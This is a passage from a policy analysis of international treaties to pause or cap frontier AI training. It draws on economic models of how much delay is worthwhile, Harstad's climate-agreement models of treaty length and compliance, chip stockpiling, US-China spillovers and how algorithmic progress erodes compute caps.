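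The effect of speed is less clear when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than living with them. If each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way, doing it later only postpones the danger. But slower development is safer if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) explain in a revised version of their paper. They still find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive, and may be high. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent halt than against a pause of a few years.

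A pause could also make later development more hurried. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Computing power also keeps growing during the pause in Gan's model, but there the danger of building a stronger system depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. If making the same advance faster is more dangerous, long pauses would remove less risk than his figures suggest.

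### How much risk is worth accepting

Another approach is to ask how much danger people should accept in return for AI's benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) compares an economy growing at 2 percent a year with one in which AI raises growth to 10 percent but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with the number γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, extra consumption matters much less to people who are already comfortable, and no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in Jones's model, followed by the shortest pause, in whole years, that brings the risk below that level in Gan's simulation.

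| γ | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% (1 year) | 57% (1 year) |
| 2 | 4.9% (3 years) | 29% (1 year) |
| 3 | 1.9% (4 years) | 26.5% (2 years) |

These limits only establish when using AI is better than never using it. A society that could still make AI much safer while giving up little should wait longer. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best until the risk can fall no further. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses, and a 2025 correction to its code revealed cases where pausing was best.

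In Jones's model, higher incomes alone are a weak reason to hurry when γ is 2 or 3, but longer lives are a strong one. A treaty that protected medical research would therefore make delay less harmful. Bostrom similarly concludes that an effective anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify a considerably longer wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, offer a different reason for delay: it gives society time to learn about the risks before a technology spreads everywhere. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up over time. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that their tentative recommendations include a tax on machine learning and restrictions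 in some sectors. Their model supports delaying some uses of AI, which a treaty could do without stopping the training of new systems.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the starting risk. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately when the starting risk is 20 percent and to wait 18 years when it is 80 percent. Estimates of how quickly research can make AI safer matter just as much, and that rate can't yet be measured because nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

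Even with better forecasts, people could disagree about how long to wait. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after about 14 years, when the chance of catastrophe is still 69 percent. The MIRI team would keep its halt in place until it had justified confidence of avoiding catastrophe, so it would reject launching then even if it accepted every number in the calculation.

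Discounting the future more heavily can lengthen or shorten the best delay. Most of the extra life in Bostrom's model lies far in the future, so caring less about distant years makes waiting more attractive. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay from about 9 years to 15. But if life after a safe launch would also be far better than life today, impatient people want it sooner. Jones's most extreme case assumes that AI immediately makes consumption infinite. With γ at 2, giving more weight to the future then cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not extend lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if it does.

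People also disagree about whose welfare should count. Bostrom sets aside future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but might lose little from a short delay. He notes that in earlier work he found that even very long delays could be justified if they made humanity more likely to survive. He argues that among people alive today, the old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the best delay.

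Another objection to counting only expected years of life, as Bostrom's simple calculation does, is that it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of humanity. By that measure, a plan that killed 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would be worthwhile, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Jones acknowledges that many people would not consider a chance of extinction equivalent to the death of the same share of the population, which could justify accepting less risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

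### When to use the time

A year of delay may be worth more at one stage of development than at another. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to become superintelligent. He suggests progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, before slowing again. For many of the starting risks and rates of progress he considers, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years.

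This favours an agreement like Plan A, which lets AI advance before a later pause, over the MIRI draft's immediate halt. But such an agreement requires states to recognise the right moment and stop in time. If the MIRI team is right that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, a government waiting for the most useful moment to pause could miss that moment.

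## Choosing how long the limits bind

Two states that want ten years of restraint can sign one ten-year treaty, or sign a one-year treaty and renew it nine times. If every renewal succeeded on the same terms, developers would face the same limits either way, but governments would behave differently because under the one-year treaty the next negotiation is always close. That makes the hold-up problem worse, because any state that invests in making restraint easier will soon have to bargain again. A long treaty postpones that negotiation, but it also fixes limits for future conditions that nobody can foresee.

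*Climate Contracts*, by the economist Bård Harstad (2012), models countries that pollute, invest in clean technology and sign agreements with each other over many years. *Legally Binding Environmental Agreements* (Harstad 2016) uses a version of this model with uncertainty to find how long an agreement should last. This section explains the model for climate first, because some of its parts have no good counterpart in AI.

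### Emissions, technology and caps

Each year, n countries decide how much to invest in clean technology, such as wind turbines. The level of pollution then randomly rises or falls, and the countries decide how much to emit.

If country i emits g_i and its clean technology can supply R_i, its energy use is

y_i = g_i + R_i.

Technology lasts for more than a year. A share q_R of last year's stock survives, and the country adds its new investment, r_i:

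R_i = q_R × (last year's R_i) + r_i.

Pollution builds up in a similar way. A share q_G of last year's stock remains, so the new stock is

G = q_G × (last year's G) + g₁ + … + g_n + θ,

where θ (theta) is a random shock that averages zero. Its variance, σ², is the average of the squared shock and measures how unpredictable pollution is.

Country i's payoff for the year is

u_i = −(b/2)(ȳ_i − y_i)² − (c/2)G² − k r_i + e × (the other countries' investment).

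Here ȳ_i is the energy country i would use if pollution did no harm, b measures how much the country suffers from using less than that, and c measures how much pollution hurts it. The country pays k for each unit of technology, and each of the other countries gains e, the spillover, from that unit without paying. Subtracting those gains from k gives the unit's net cost to all the countries together, K = k − (n − 1)e. The yearly discount factor is δ.

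In Harstad's model, countries can agree on emissions caps but not on investment, so their agreement is an incomplete contract. He chose this set-up because real climate agreements have left technology to national governments. He also assumes that countries obey their caps, perhaps because ratified treaties become domestic law, and the model includes no threats of retaliation against countries that cheat.

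### How a short agreement can backfire

Without an agreement, each country pollutes too much because it ignores the harm to others. It also invests too little in clean technology. If it builds wind turbines and emits less, a further ton of pollution does less damage, and the other countries respond by emitting more and, the following year, investing less. With n countries, the investing country gets only 1/n of the benefit of its own technology.

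A short agreement does not solve this. Harstad defines it as one that sets caps after governments' technology is in place and ends before they can build more. A country with plenty of clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners press it to cut further. In the University of Oslo's *Professor of economics*, Harstad gives the example of Denmark, which had invested heavily in wind power. In European Union talks, Poland, which had little renewable energy, argued that cuts would be easier for Denmark. In the model, bargaining leaves every country equally far below its ideal energy use, however much it invested beforehand, so the investor again keeps only 1/n of the benefit.

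The prospect of an agreement then lowers investment further. Countries expect the caps to reduce pollution anyway, so an extra turbine would prevent less damage. If the harm from lower investment outweighs the benefit of lower pollution, everyone is worse off than with no agreement.

This happens in a simple example with two countries and no spillovers or shocks, where K, b and c are all 1, δ is 0.95, and q_R and q_G are both 0.9. The numbers are convenient choices and do not describe real countries. The last column shows how far each country falls short of the best possible outcome each year, as a multiple of the cost of one unit of technology.

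| Arrangement | Technology per country, below best level | Pollution stock | Yearly loss per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.564 |
| Caps agreed each year, after investing | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.625 |
| Caps agreed each year, before investing | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.091 |
| Caps agreed once, for all future years | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the two countries agree on caps after investing, pollution falls by more than a third, but both are worse off than they would be without an agreement. Large shocks would make this kind of agreement more beneficial, because countries without one adjust too weakly to bad news. In this example, though, the variance of the shocks would have to exceed about 5.5 before the agreement left the countries better off, which is far above any value considered below.

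Governments cannot easily escape the problem by refusing to negotiate, because once they have invested, they all gain from agreeing on caps. The damage occurs because they know in advance that the talks will happen.

How much weight this deserves is debatable. The Danish case shows that governments bargain in the way Harstad describes, but not that any country built fewer turbines because it expected such bargaining. In a later survey, *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), he accepts that two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, are too few to learn much from, but points out that other economists have found the same underinvestment in models with different assumptions about technology. There is better empirical evidence that regulation encourages investment than that expected bargaining discourages it, since several of the studies he cites found that regulation can lead to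 new technology.

### Longer agreements and tighter caps

Suppose the countries instead agree on caps that last T years, and then invest. In every year except the last, a country that builds more clean technology can use more energy, and it keeps the whole direct benefit because its partners cannot respond by lowering its cap. If there are no spillovers, it invests exactly the right amount in those years.

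A country invests less in the last year of an agreement, because some of the new technology will still be there when the next negotiation starts and will weaken its bargaining position. Technology built early in a long agreement weakens that position much less. In the example, after accounting for wear and discounting, a unit of technology keeps about 86 percent of its value after one year but only 21 percent after ten.

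Harstad compares what each country invests with what would be best for all of them under the same cap. The shortfall is

(n − 1)(e + δq_R K/n)/b in the last year, and

(n − 1)e(1 − δq_R)/b in earlier years.

With a spillover of 0.1, these are about 0.53 and 0.015. There is a small shortfall in the earlier years because each country ignores how its investment benefits the other.

Tighter caps can make up for part of the investment shortfall. A country allowed to emit very little needs another source of energy, so it invests more in building one. The best agreement therefore sets caps below the level governments would choose once the technology was in place. This gap equals the investment shortfall multiplied by b/(b + cn²), a fraction that is one-fifth in the example. The gap is about 0.106 for last-year caps and about 0.003 for earlier caps. Without spillovers, the gaps would be about 0.086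 and zero.

The only year of a one-year agreement is also its last, so all its caps need this extra strictness. Harstad concludes that shorter agreements should be more ambitious, and that any agreement should become harder to satisfy as it nears its end.

In the model, the planned cap is the same in the last year as in the year before, and a one-year agreement has the same cap as a ten-year one, apart from corrections for past shocks. The cap becomes harder to meet because countries have built less technology, so this conclusion is not advice to keep lowering the cap in the treaty. Towards the end of an agreement, the caps will look unreasonably tight to governments, given the technology they have. If governments expected to be able to loosen the caps for that reason alone, they would have even less reason to invest.

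Countries could also make up for an agreement's short length by subsidising trade in clean technology, so that an investor earns more from the benefits it creates abroad. Harstad finds that with a large enough subsidy, short agreements produce the best possible outcome. The length of an agreement matters most when governments cannot use such a subsidy.

### Why the best agreement may still end

If the future were certain, the best agreement would never expire, since every new negotiation brings another year of poor investment. But fixed caps cannot respond to shocks, and the shocks add up. In the example, the variance of the pollution stock around its planned level is σ² after one year and 1.81σ² after two, and it eventually approaches 5.26σ². A new agreement lets governments set caps that fit the actual level of pollution.

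Each extra year therefore postpones the hold-up problem but adds a year of outdated caps. The best length is finite if, and only if,

(e + K/n)(e(2 − δq_R) + δq_R K/n) < bc q_G² σ² / [q_R(1 − q_G²)(1 − δq_G²)(n − 1)²].

Without spillovers, the left side in the example is 0.5 × 0.4275, or about 0.214, and the right side is about 20.55σ², so the best agreement has an end date if the variance σ² is above 0.0104. With a spillover of 0.1, the left side rises to 0.6 × 0.542, or about 0.325, and the threshold rises to 0.0158.

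Above those thresholds, the best length can be found by comparing the total losses from hold-up and uncertainty under agreements of different lengths.

| Variance of the yearly shock | Best length with no spillover | Best length with a spillover of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No end date | No end date |
| 0.015 | 10 years | No end date |
| 0.02 | 7 years | 13 years |
| 0.05 | 4 years | 5 years |
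| 0.1 | 2 years | 3 years |

Spillovers make the best agreement longer because countries already invest too little, so a further drop in investment before each negotiation does more harm. Having more countries also lengthens it, since each keeps a smaller share of the benefit from its technology when the caps are renegotiated. With ten countries and no spillover, the variance threshold rises from 0.0104 to about 0.034. Durable technology also favours a longer agreement because more of it survives into the next negotiation. If only half the technology lasted from one year to the next, the threshold would fall to about 0.003.

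The best length is sensitive to the variance, which negotiators would know only roughly, so they would do better to err on the long side. With a variance of 0.02 and no spillover, a series of seven-year agreements causes the least loss. Ten-year agreements cause only about 1 percent more loss than that, and an agreement that never ends causes 14 percent more, but one-year agreements cause nearly 2.7 times as much.

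These lengths depend on what governments expect after the agreement expires. Harstad assumes that they will replace it with an equally good one, and notes that a longer term is better if they expect something worse. A government that thinks it has only one chance to get a treaty should therefore want that treaty to last. In the example, if the two countries expect never to have another agreement after the first one ends, an end date is worthwhile only when the variance exceeds about 0.23, more than 20 times the original threshold.

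Harstad also assumes here that countries cannot change the caps before the agreement ends. In the Belfer Center's *Treaty Design and Duration*, he calls the usual case for short commitments flawed, partly because governments can renegotiate a long treaty while its existing caps stay in force. This would let them respond to new information without setting an early end date.

Negotiating caps for more distant years may take extra effort, and Harstad argues in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (2010) that this could make a finite agreement best even without uncertainty. When the hold-up problem is already decades away, postponing it by another year brings little benefit today, which may not justify the effort of negotiating that year's caps.

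### What the model's parts could mean for AI

In an AI agreement, emissions could correspond to the compute a country uses to train frontier systems. Pollution would be the danger that builds up as systems and the knowledge behind them improve. Clean technology would be anything that lets a country get AI's benefits with less of that training, such as safe specialised systems or better ways to use existing models.

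| Symbol | In the climate model | Nearest counterpart in AI | Effect of a higher value on best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Countries negotiating | States that accept limits | Longer |
| K | Net cost of clean technology | Net cost of safer substitutes for frontier systems | Longer |
| e | Free benefit to each other country | Benefit from a rival's safety research or safer systems | Longer |
| q_R | Share of technology that lasts a year | Share of those substitutes still useful a year later | Longer |
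| σ² | Unpredictability of pollution | Unpredictability of the danger from a given amount of training | Shorter |
| b | Harm from using too little energy | Harm from going without more capable AI | Shorter |
| c | Harm from pollution | Harm from accumulated danger | Shorter |
| q_G | Share of pollution that lasts a year | Share of dangerous systems and knowledge that lasts a year | Shorter |
| δ | Weight on next year's payoff | The same | Longer or shorter |

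Several of these factors point towards a shorter agreement for AI than for climate. An agreement between the United States and China alone would have only two parties (n = 2), so each would keep half the benefit of its substitutes when they renegotiated. A country in climate talks with dozens of others would keep far less. Uncertainty about AI also seems large, since even developers struggle to predict what their next models will be able to do.

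Dangerous knowledge may also last longer than pollution. Once anyone can download a model, governments probably can't remove every copy. In the example with no spillover, raising q_G from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the variance threshold from 0.0104 to about 0.0003, because errors in the caps accumulate for much longer and governments gain more from a chance to correct them.

Published safety research would have the opposite effect, because rivals could use it freely. So would substitutes that stay useful for years, though a safety method designed for one generation of models may not work on the next. Choosing a length from the formula would require estimates of how much rivals would benefit from the research, how long the substitutes would stay useful, and the variance.

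The lengths in the table above are also not forecasts for AI, because Harstad's periods can be of any length and a year is only a convenient choice for the climate example. If the periods in an AI model were six months long, a seven-period agreement would last three and a half years. But the discount factor, the survival rates and the variance would all have to be reset for six-month periods, which would probably change the best number of periods.

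Greater harm from AI (a higher c) weakens the case for a long treaty by making an end date more likely to be worthwhile. In the example, doubling c halves the variance threshold. Mistakes in the caps then do more damage, and the countries in Harstad's model correct them when they negotiate again. This result doesn't determine how much restraint they should seek, and they could follow one strict agreement with another.

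Existing proposals for AI agreements differ widely in how long the agreement would last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests ending an agreement after five years, during which states would set up an organisation to judge when to relax its limits. The MIRI draft has no end date. In Harstad's terms, that difference could come from beliefs about uncertainty or about what would happen after the agreement expired. Someone who expects an uncontrolled race to resume has a strong reason to prefer an agreement with no end date.

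### Where the comparison breaks down

Harstad's model assumes that countries always obey their caps. A state that doubts its rival's compliance must consider how long the limits can be enforced, as well as which length best balances investment and flexibility. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a secret project would need less time to catch up with the frontier two years into the pause than at its start, because computing power keeps growing. If states could enforce a pause for only 18 months, it would hardly matter that a seven-year treaty would be best for investment.

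Doubts about compliance also undermine the advice to make limits hardest to meet near the end of a treaty. States are already most tempted to cheat as a treaty expires, and an unusually strict cap would add to the temptation. Harstad can recommend such caps because no state in his model breaks them. An AI treaty designer may need to set final-year limits that states will still obey, even if that means less investment.

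The countries in the model are also more alike than the leading AI powers. They can start with different amounts of technology and want different amounts of energy, but they pay the same price for technology and suffer equally from pollution. The United States and China may disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much they would lose by waiting. Harstad's survey mentions related results by Schmidt and Strausz for two unequal countries, so the basic trade-off may still hold when countries are unequal. But inequality does remove his reason for expecting all the parties to want an agreement of the same length.

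Spillovers are harder to interpret when one country leads. In Harstad's model, spillovers help the country that receives them without hurting the one that invested. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the lagging country initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, which the leader may regard as a loss. If safety research also reveals how to build stronger systems, a government might keep it secret, and a long treaty might not persuade it to invest more in work that its rival could use.

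In the pollution model, harm is gradual and reversible. Doubling the stock of pollution quadruples the damage, but no level causes a catastrophe. When countries follow the best possible plan, they invest more after a bad shock and bring pollution back to its usual level the following year. A cap that is slightly too loose does about as much harm as one that is too tight by the same amount. With AI, a cap that is too tight might delay useful systems by a year, while one that is too loose might allow a catastrophe that no later negotiation could undo. Someone designing an AI agreement who worried about such a catastrophe would want the power to tighten limits quickly, but might still refuse to let them expire.

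The countries in Harstad's model also have no interest in getting ahead of one another. A country cannot use better wind turbines to coerce its neighbours, but a government that expects an AI lead to bring military power will prepare for the treaty's end, perhaps by stockpiling chips. Harstad worries that countries will invest too little in the last year of a climate treaty. Under an AI treaty, they might invest too much in the wrong things, and a tighter cap on training would not stop them from buying the chips.

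## Allowing for investment and its spillovers

Investments that a training cap doesn't cover can strengthen or weaken the treaty. Developing safe medical AI or better inspection equipment makes the limits easier to keep, but a state that stockpiles chips can pull ahead faster if it breaks the limits.

### Sorting the investments

| Investment | Effect on restraint | Who benefits | How much reaches rivals |
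|---|---|---|---|
| Safe specialised systems | People give up less under a cap | Mainly their users | A lot if developers publish them, otherwise little |
| Safety research | Reduces danger, but can make stronger systems more attractive to build | Everyone the systems could harm | A lot if published |
| Verification tools | Cheating is easier to detect | All parties | Nearly everything, since both sides must trust the tools |
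| Defences, such as secure networks | Less harm if a rival cheats, but also less harm from racing | Mainly the country that installs them | Software fixes spread; secure networks do not |
| Chips and data centres | Breakout is faster | Their owner | Little, apart from smuggling and rental |
| Capability research | Breakout needs fewer chips | The first developer, then its rivals | Much of it, often within months |

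These categories overlap. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improved both safety and performance by training models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers also need chips, so a treaty that restricts chips too severely could slow their work.

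### Using technology to make promises credible

Harstad's model of treaty length assumes that countries obey their caps. Harstad, Lancia and Russo drop that assumption in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2019). In their climate model, each country repeatedly chooses how much to invest in technology and then whether to emit a little or a lot. If one country breaks the agreement, every country returns to high emissions permanently.

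Let V be what a country gains each year from the agreement, compared with having none, and T what it gains by cheating once before the others respond. With a discount factor of δ, the country complies if

T ≤ δV/(1 − δ).

If governments are patient enough, they comply even when everyone invests the efficient amount, and the treaty needs no special rules on technology. Otherwise, the best agreement uses investment to reduce the temptation to cheat. Clean technology lowers T because a country with plenty of wind power gains less from burning coal. "Brown" technology, such as oil-drilling equipment, raises T. The agreement should therefore require more clean technology, and less brown technology, than would otherwise be efficient.

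Suppose V is 2, T is 10 and δ is 0.8. The right-hand side is 8, which is less than T, so the country cheats. Extra wind turbines that cost 0.1 a year more than they return might reduce T to 7.5. V falls to 1.9 and the right-hand side to 7.6, which is now more than T, so the country complies. The turbines are worth their annual loss because they save an agreement worth far more.

Harstad and colleagues also find that countries should invest less than the efficient amount in adaptation, such as infrastructure that withstands a harsher climate. They call this their most controversial result. A well-protected country suffers less from its own emissions and would lose less if the agreement collapsed, so it has more reason to cheat.

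The result for reluctant countries is just as awkward for negotiators, who often offer easier terms to those with the least to gain. In the model, these countries must invest the most in clean technology, or the least in the other types, because they are the most tempted to cheat. Agreements with few members also need larger adjustments to investment, since each member loses less if the agreement fails.

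The Kyoto climate treaty fits this account. The European Union invested heavily in renewable energy and largely complied, while Canada invested in extracting oil from tar sands and withdrew in 2011. But Canada's oil reserves could explain both its investment and its withdrawal, so the comparison is weak evidence that one caused the other.

### When clean technology weakens the threat

Too much clean technology can make it harder to punish cheating. In the model in *Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2021), countries can choose any level of emissions. A country that has already built many wind turbines has little reason to burn more coal, even to punish a partner that failed to build its share. If the partner expects a mild response, it may not invest. The best agreement then keeps investment below the efficient level, and countries punish anyone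 who builds too much.

This happens when clean technology is cheap. Let b measure how much countries suffer from using less energy, and k how steeply the cost of clean technology rises as they build more. Harstad shows that countries can keep the efficient agreement only if the discount factor is at least k/(b + 2k), to deter excess emissions, and at least (b − k)/(2b), to deter underinvestment.

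| k as a multiple of b | Minimum δ to deter excess emissions | Minimum δ to deter underinvestment | Adjustment if δ is slightly too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.45 | Less clean technology |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Borderline case |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | More clean technology than the permitted emissions would justify |

Neither minimum can exceed one-half, so a government that values next year's benefits at 90 percent of today's would comply unless it expected cheating to go unanswered for more than six years. In this version of the climate model, the adjustments therefore matter only if governments are very impatient or slow to detect cheating. The adjustments could matter much more for AI if a single breach brought a large advantage.

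The threat of punishment also weakens only if governments fix the amount of investment in advance. If they tax emissions instead, firms that see the agreement failing invest less in clean technology, and emissions rise. That makes the punishment stronger, provided governments can tell when someone has cheated.

### What this could mean for AI

These papers are about climate, so applying them to AI is an inference. If safe specialised systems again play the role of clean technology, chips and capability research play that of brown technology. An AI treaty might therefore require states to fund more specialised systems, and buy fewer chips, than would otherwise be efficient. Such requirements would matter especially in a treaty between only the United States and China, because small agreements are harder to enforce in the model. Extra funding for verification tools could also be justified,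 since Harstad shows that countries can agree to deeper cuts when they are more likely to detect cheating.

Defences are harder to judge. In the prisoners' dilemma described earlier, a state that races gains 4 but harms both states, including itself, by 3. Suppose both states install defences that reduce the harm to 2.2. Cheating then brings 1.8 in the first year instead of 1, and the race that follows leaves each state worse off by only 0.4 a year instead of 2. The discount factor needed to sustain the agreement rises from one-third to 0.82.

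But the same defences make a failed treaty much less damaging. This benefit doesn't count in the model because nobody cheats under the best agreement. A real treaty could collapse because of a false alarm or a change of government, so its designer should be reluctant to discourage defences. Defences that protect a state only from its rival's AI would also reduce that state's fear of being the only one to hold back.

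Punishment could be weak if states destroyed their chips or came to rely entirely on safe substitutes, because they might then be unable or unwilling to resume racing after a rival cheated. Keeping some chips in sealed, monitored storage would preserve the threat of racing, but it would also give a cheating state something to seize. Sanctions would avoid this trade-off because they do not require the punishing state to train AI models.

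A rule of more safety research and fewer chips could also fail if the research depends heavily on chips. Harstad and colleagues find that when clean and brown technologies strongly depend on each other, the best agreement either increases both or reduces both, depending on which has the greater effect on the temptation to cheat. For AI, a treaty might allow extra chips for safety research if inspectors could ensure that nobody used them to train frontier systems.

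### Building up before talks or expiry

Investing in chips could reverse the hold-up problem. Investing in clean technology can weaken a country's position in climate talks, but a state with more computing power does better if AI talks fail, so it can demand better terms.

Suppose an agreement is worth a total of 10 to two states. Without it, state A would get x and state B would get y. If they split the gains from agreeing equally, A receives 5 + (x − y)/2. Suppose A can also build a data centre, at a net cost of 0.8, that would raise x by 1 and lower y by 1. A's share would rise by 1, so A gains 0.2 by building even if the agreement leaves the data centre idle. If B does the same, each state's share returns to its original level and each has wasted 0.8.

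Limits based on what each state already owns would reward this behaviour even more directly. If a treaty halved every state's stock of chips, a state that doubled its stock before signing would end up with as many chips as it had originally. An expiry date also gives states a reason to build up their stocks, because they expect either a new negotiation or a race when the treaty ends. They would probably do most of this near the expiry date, since chips bought many years earlier would be outdated.

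Governments have rushed to build or test weapons before limits took effect. Japan hurried to finish the battleship Mutsu before the Washington naval conference opened in November 1921, and then refused to scrap it. To restore the balance, the resulting treaty let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. France carried out six nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996 before signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and China stopped testing only two months before it signed. A few famous cases don't show how common such build-ups are, and nuclear tests mainly provide knowledge rather than bargaining power.

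AI investment is growing quickly, for reasons that may be unrelated to a treaty. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate during a two-year cap on training, developers would have about six times as much computing power when the cap expired. A cap that did not restrict chip purchases could therefore end with a very large jump.

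Some people in Washington also want to build a bigger lead before accepting restraint. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes Qian's conversations with several who favoured tighter chip controls so that the United States could slow down more comfortably. Nobody gave her a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have time to slow down. They are all seeking a safety margin rather than better treaty terms, but China could reasonably respond to either aim by building more.

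### How much reaches rivals

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. The research group Epoch AI finds they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months, but CAISI included non-public tests.

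The gap also varies by skill. Import AI (2026) quotes a UK AI Security Institute finding that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested Chinese models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for the newer Chinese model GLM-5.3.

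Chinese developers make advances of their own, so comparing their lag with the gap in computing power is a better guide to spillovers than the lag alone. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, this sevenfold gap would take a little over two years to close. A lag of only seven or eight months suggests that Chinese developers get substantial help from something other than chips in China.

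Foreign ideas and models are one likely source, but there are others. Chinese firms rent chips abroad, and American computing power is divided among competing companies that use much of it to serve customers. Smugglers also bring chips into China, and trade data cited by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* suggest that $3 billion worth came through Malaysia.

Distillation is a more direct route. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

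Tom's Hardware also reports an estimate that the lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if measures against distillation slow Chinese developers further. Even if the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell how much distillation had helped Chinese developers, because the United States tightened its rules on chip rental at about the same time.

Researchers in the United States and China already publish AI safety work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and that it has remained the largest since. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. These counts include only published work, so we can infer little from them about what companies keep secret.

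Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification tools and shared safety procedures than on evaluations or shared computing infrastructure. Testing whether a model can help build weapons may require secret information about those weapons, and shared computers could help a rival train stronger systems. Verification has risks too, since a state could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool or learn about a rival's security while inspecting its data centres. Rivals have shared safety technology selectively before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

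### When to change the terms and when to limit investment directly

By the logic of Harstad's length formula, spillovers from safety research and safe specialised systems support a longer treaty with tighter caps.

But those spillovers can make a promise to invest harder to enforce. Harstad and colleagues find that when similar countries benefit greatly from each other's technology, each is tempted to let the others pay for it. The best agreement may then have to call for less investment from everyone. Sharing is more useful when countries differ, because a willing country's investment can make a reluctant one less tempted to cheat. If the United States and China see the danger differently, the more worried government could have good reason to fund tools and safe systems for both.

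Capability spillovers do not support a longer or stricter training cap in the same way. They can discourage cheating if the other side would soon catch up, but the measured lags come mostly from released models. A rival cannot query a secret model to distil it, so a secret project might keep its lead for much longer than seven months. Published algorithms and open-weight models could also help countries outside the treaty approach its limits. States would need separate rules on publication, model releases and security to address this.

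Chips need separate limits, even though few of their benefits reach rivals. A longer treaty delays the final build-up without preventing it, and a stricter training cap could leave more chips idle and ready to use when it expires. A treaty could instead limit chip purchases throughout its term. It could also base each state's allowance on the chips it owned at a date before talks began, so that states could not increase their allowances by adding chips during the negotiations.

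The order of investment and restraint also matters. The European Union asked its members for renewable-energy plans by 2010, and their annual emissions limits began in 2013. Harstad and colleagues suggest that this order helped enforcement because countries could make their cooperation depend on what others had already installed. An AI treaty could similarly require working inspection systems before its training caps took effect, and limit chip purchases in the meantime to prevent a last-minute build-up.

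## Keeping limits current as the technology changes

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a fixed compute cap weakens. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every d months, then after t months a cap of C operations allows the same capabilities that a cap of C × 2^(t/d) operations would have allowed at signing.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

A widely used 2024 estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, put d at about eight months. At that rate, a fixed cap would become about 180 times looser in five years. More recent estimates of d tend to be shorter. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the evidence, gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which makes d about 3.6 months. Its 80 percent range is twofold to 50-fold a year. The table shows how many times looser a fixed cap would become at each rate.

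| Years after signature | Twofold a year | Tenfold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | about 312 million |

At the tenfold yearly rate, a run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations would after two years produce roughly what a run of 10^26 operations could have produced when the agreement was signed. A run just under 10^22 operations, which the draft allows without permission or monitored chips, would by then produce roughly what a run at the cap could have produced at signing.

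To keep the cap as strict as it was originally, states would have to lower it to 10^23 operations after one year, 10^22 after two and 10^19 after five. A single H100 chip could perform 10^19 operations in about three hours. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if, for example, one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

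The five-year figures are the least reliable, because they depend on progress continuing at the same rate under a treaty. All the estimates come from years when developers were free to make their training runs larger.

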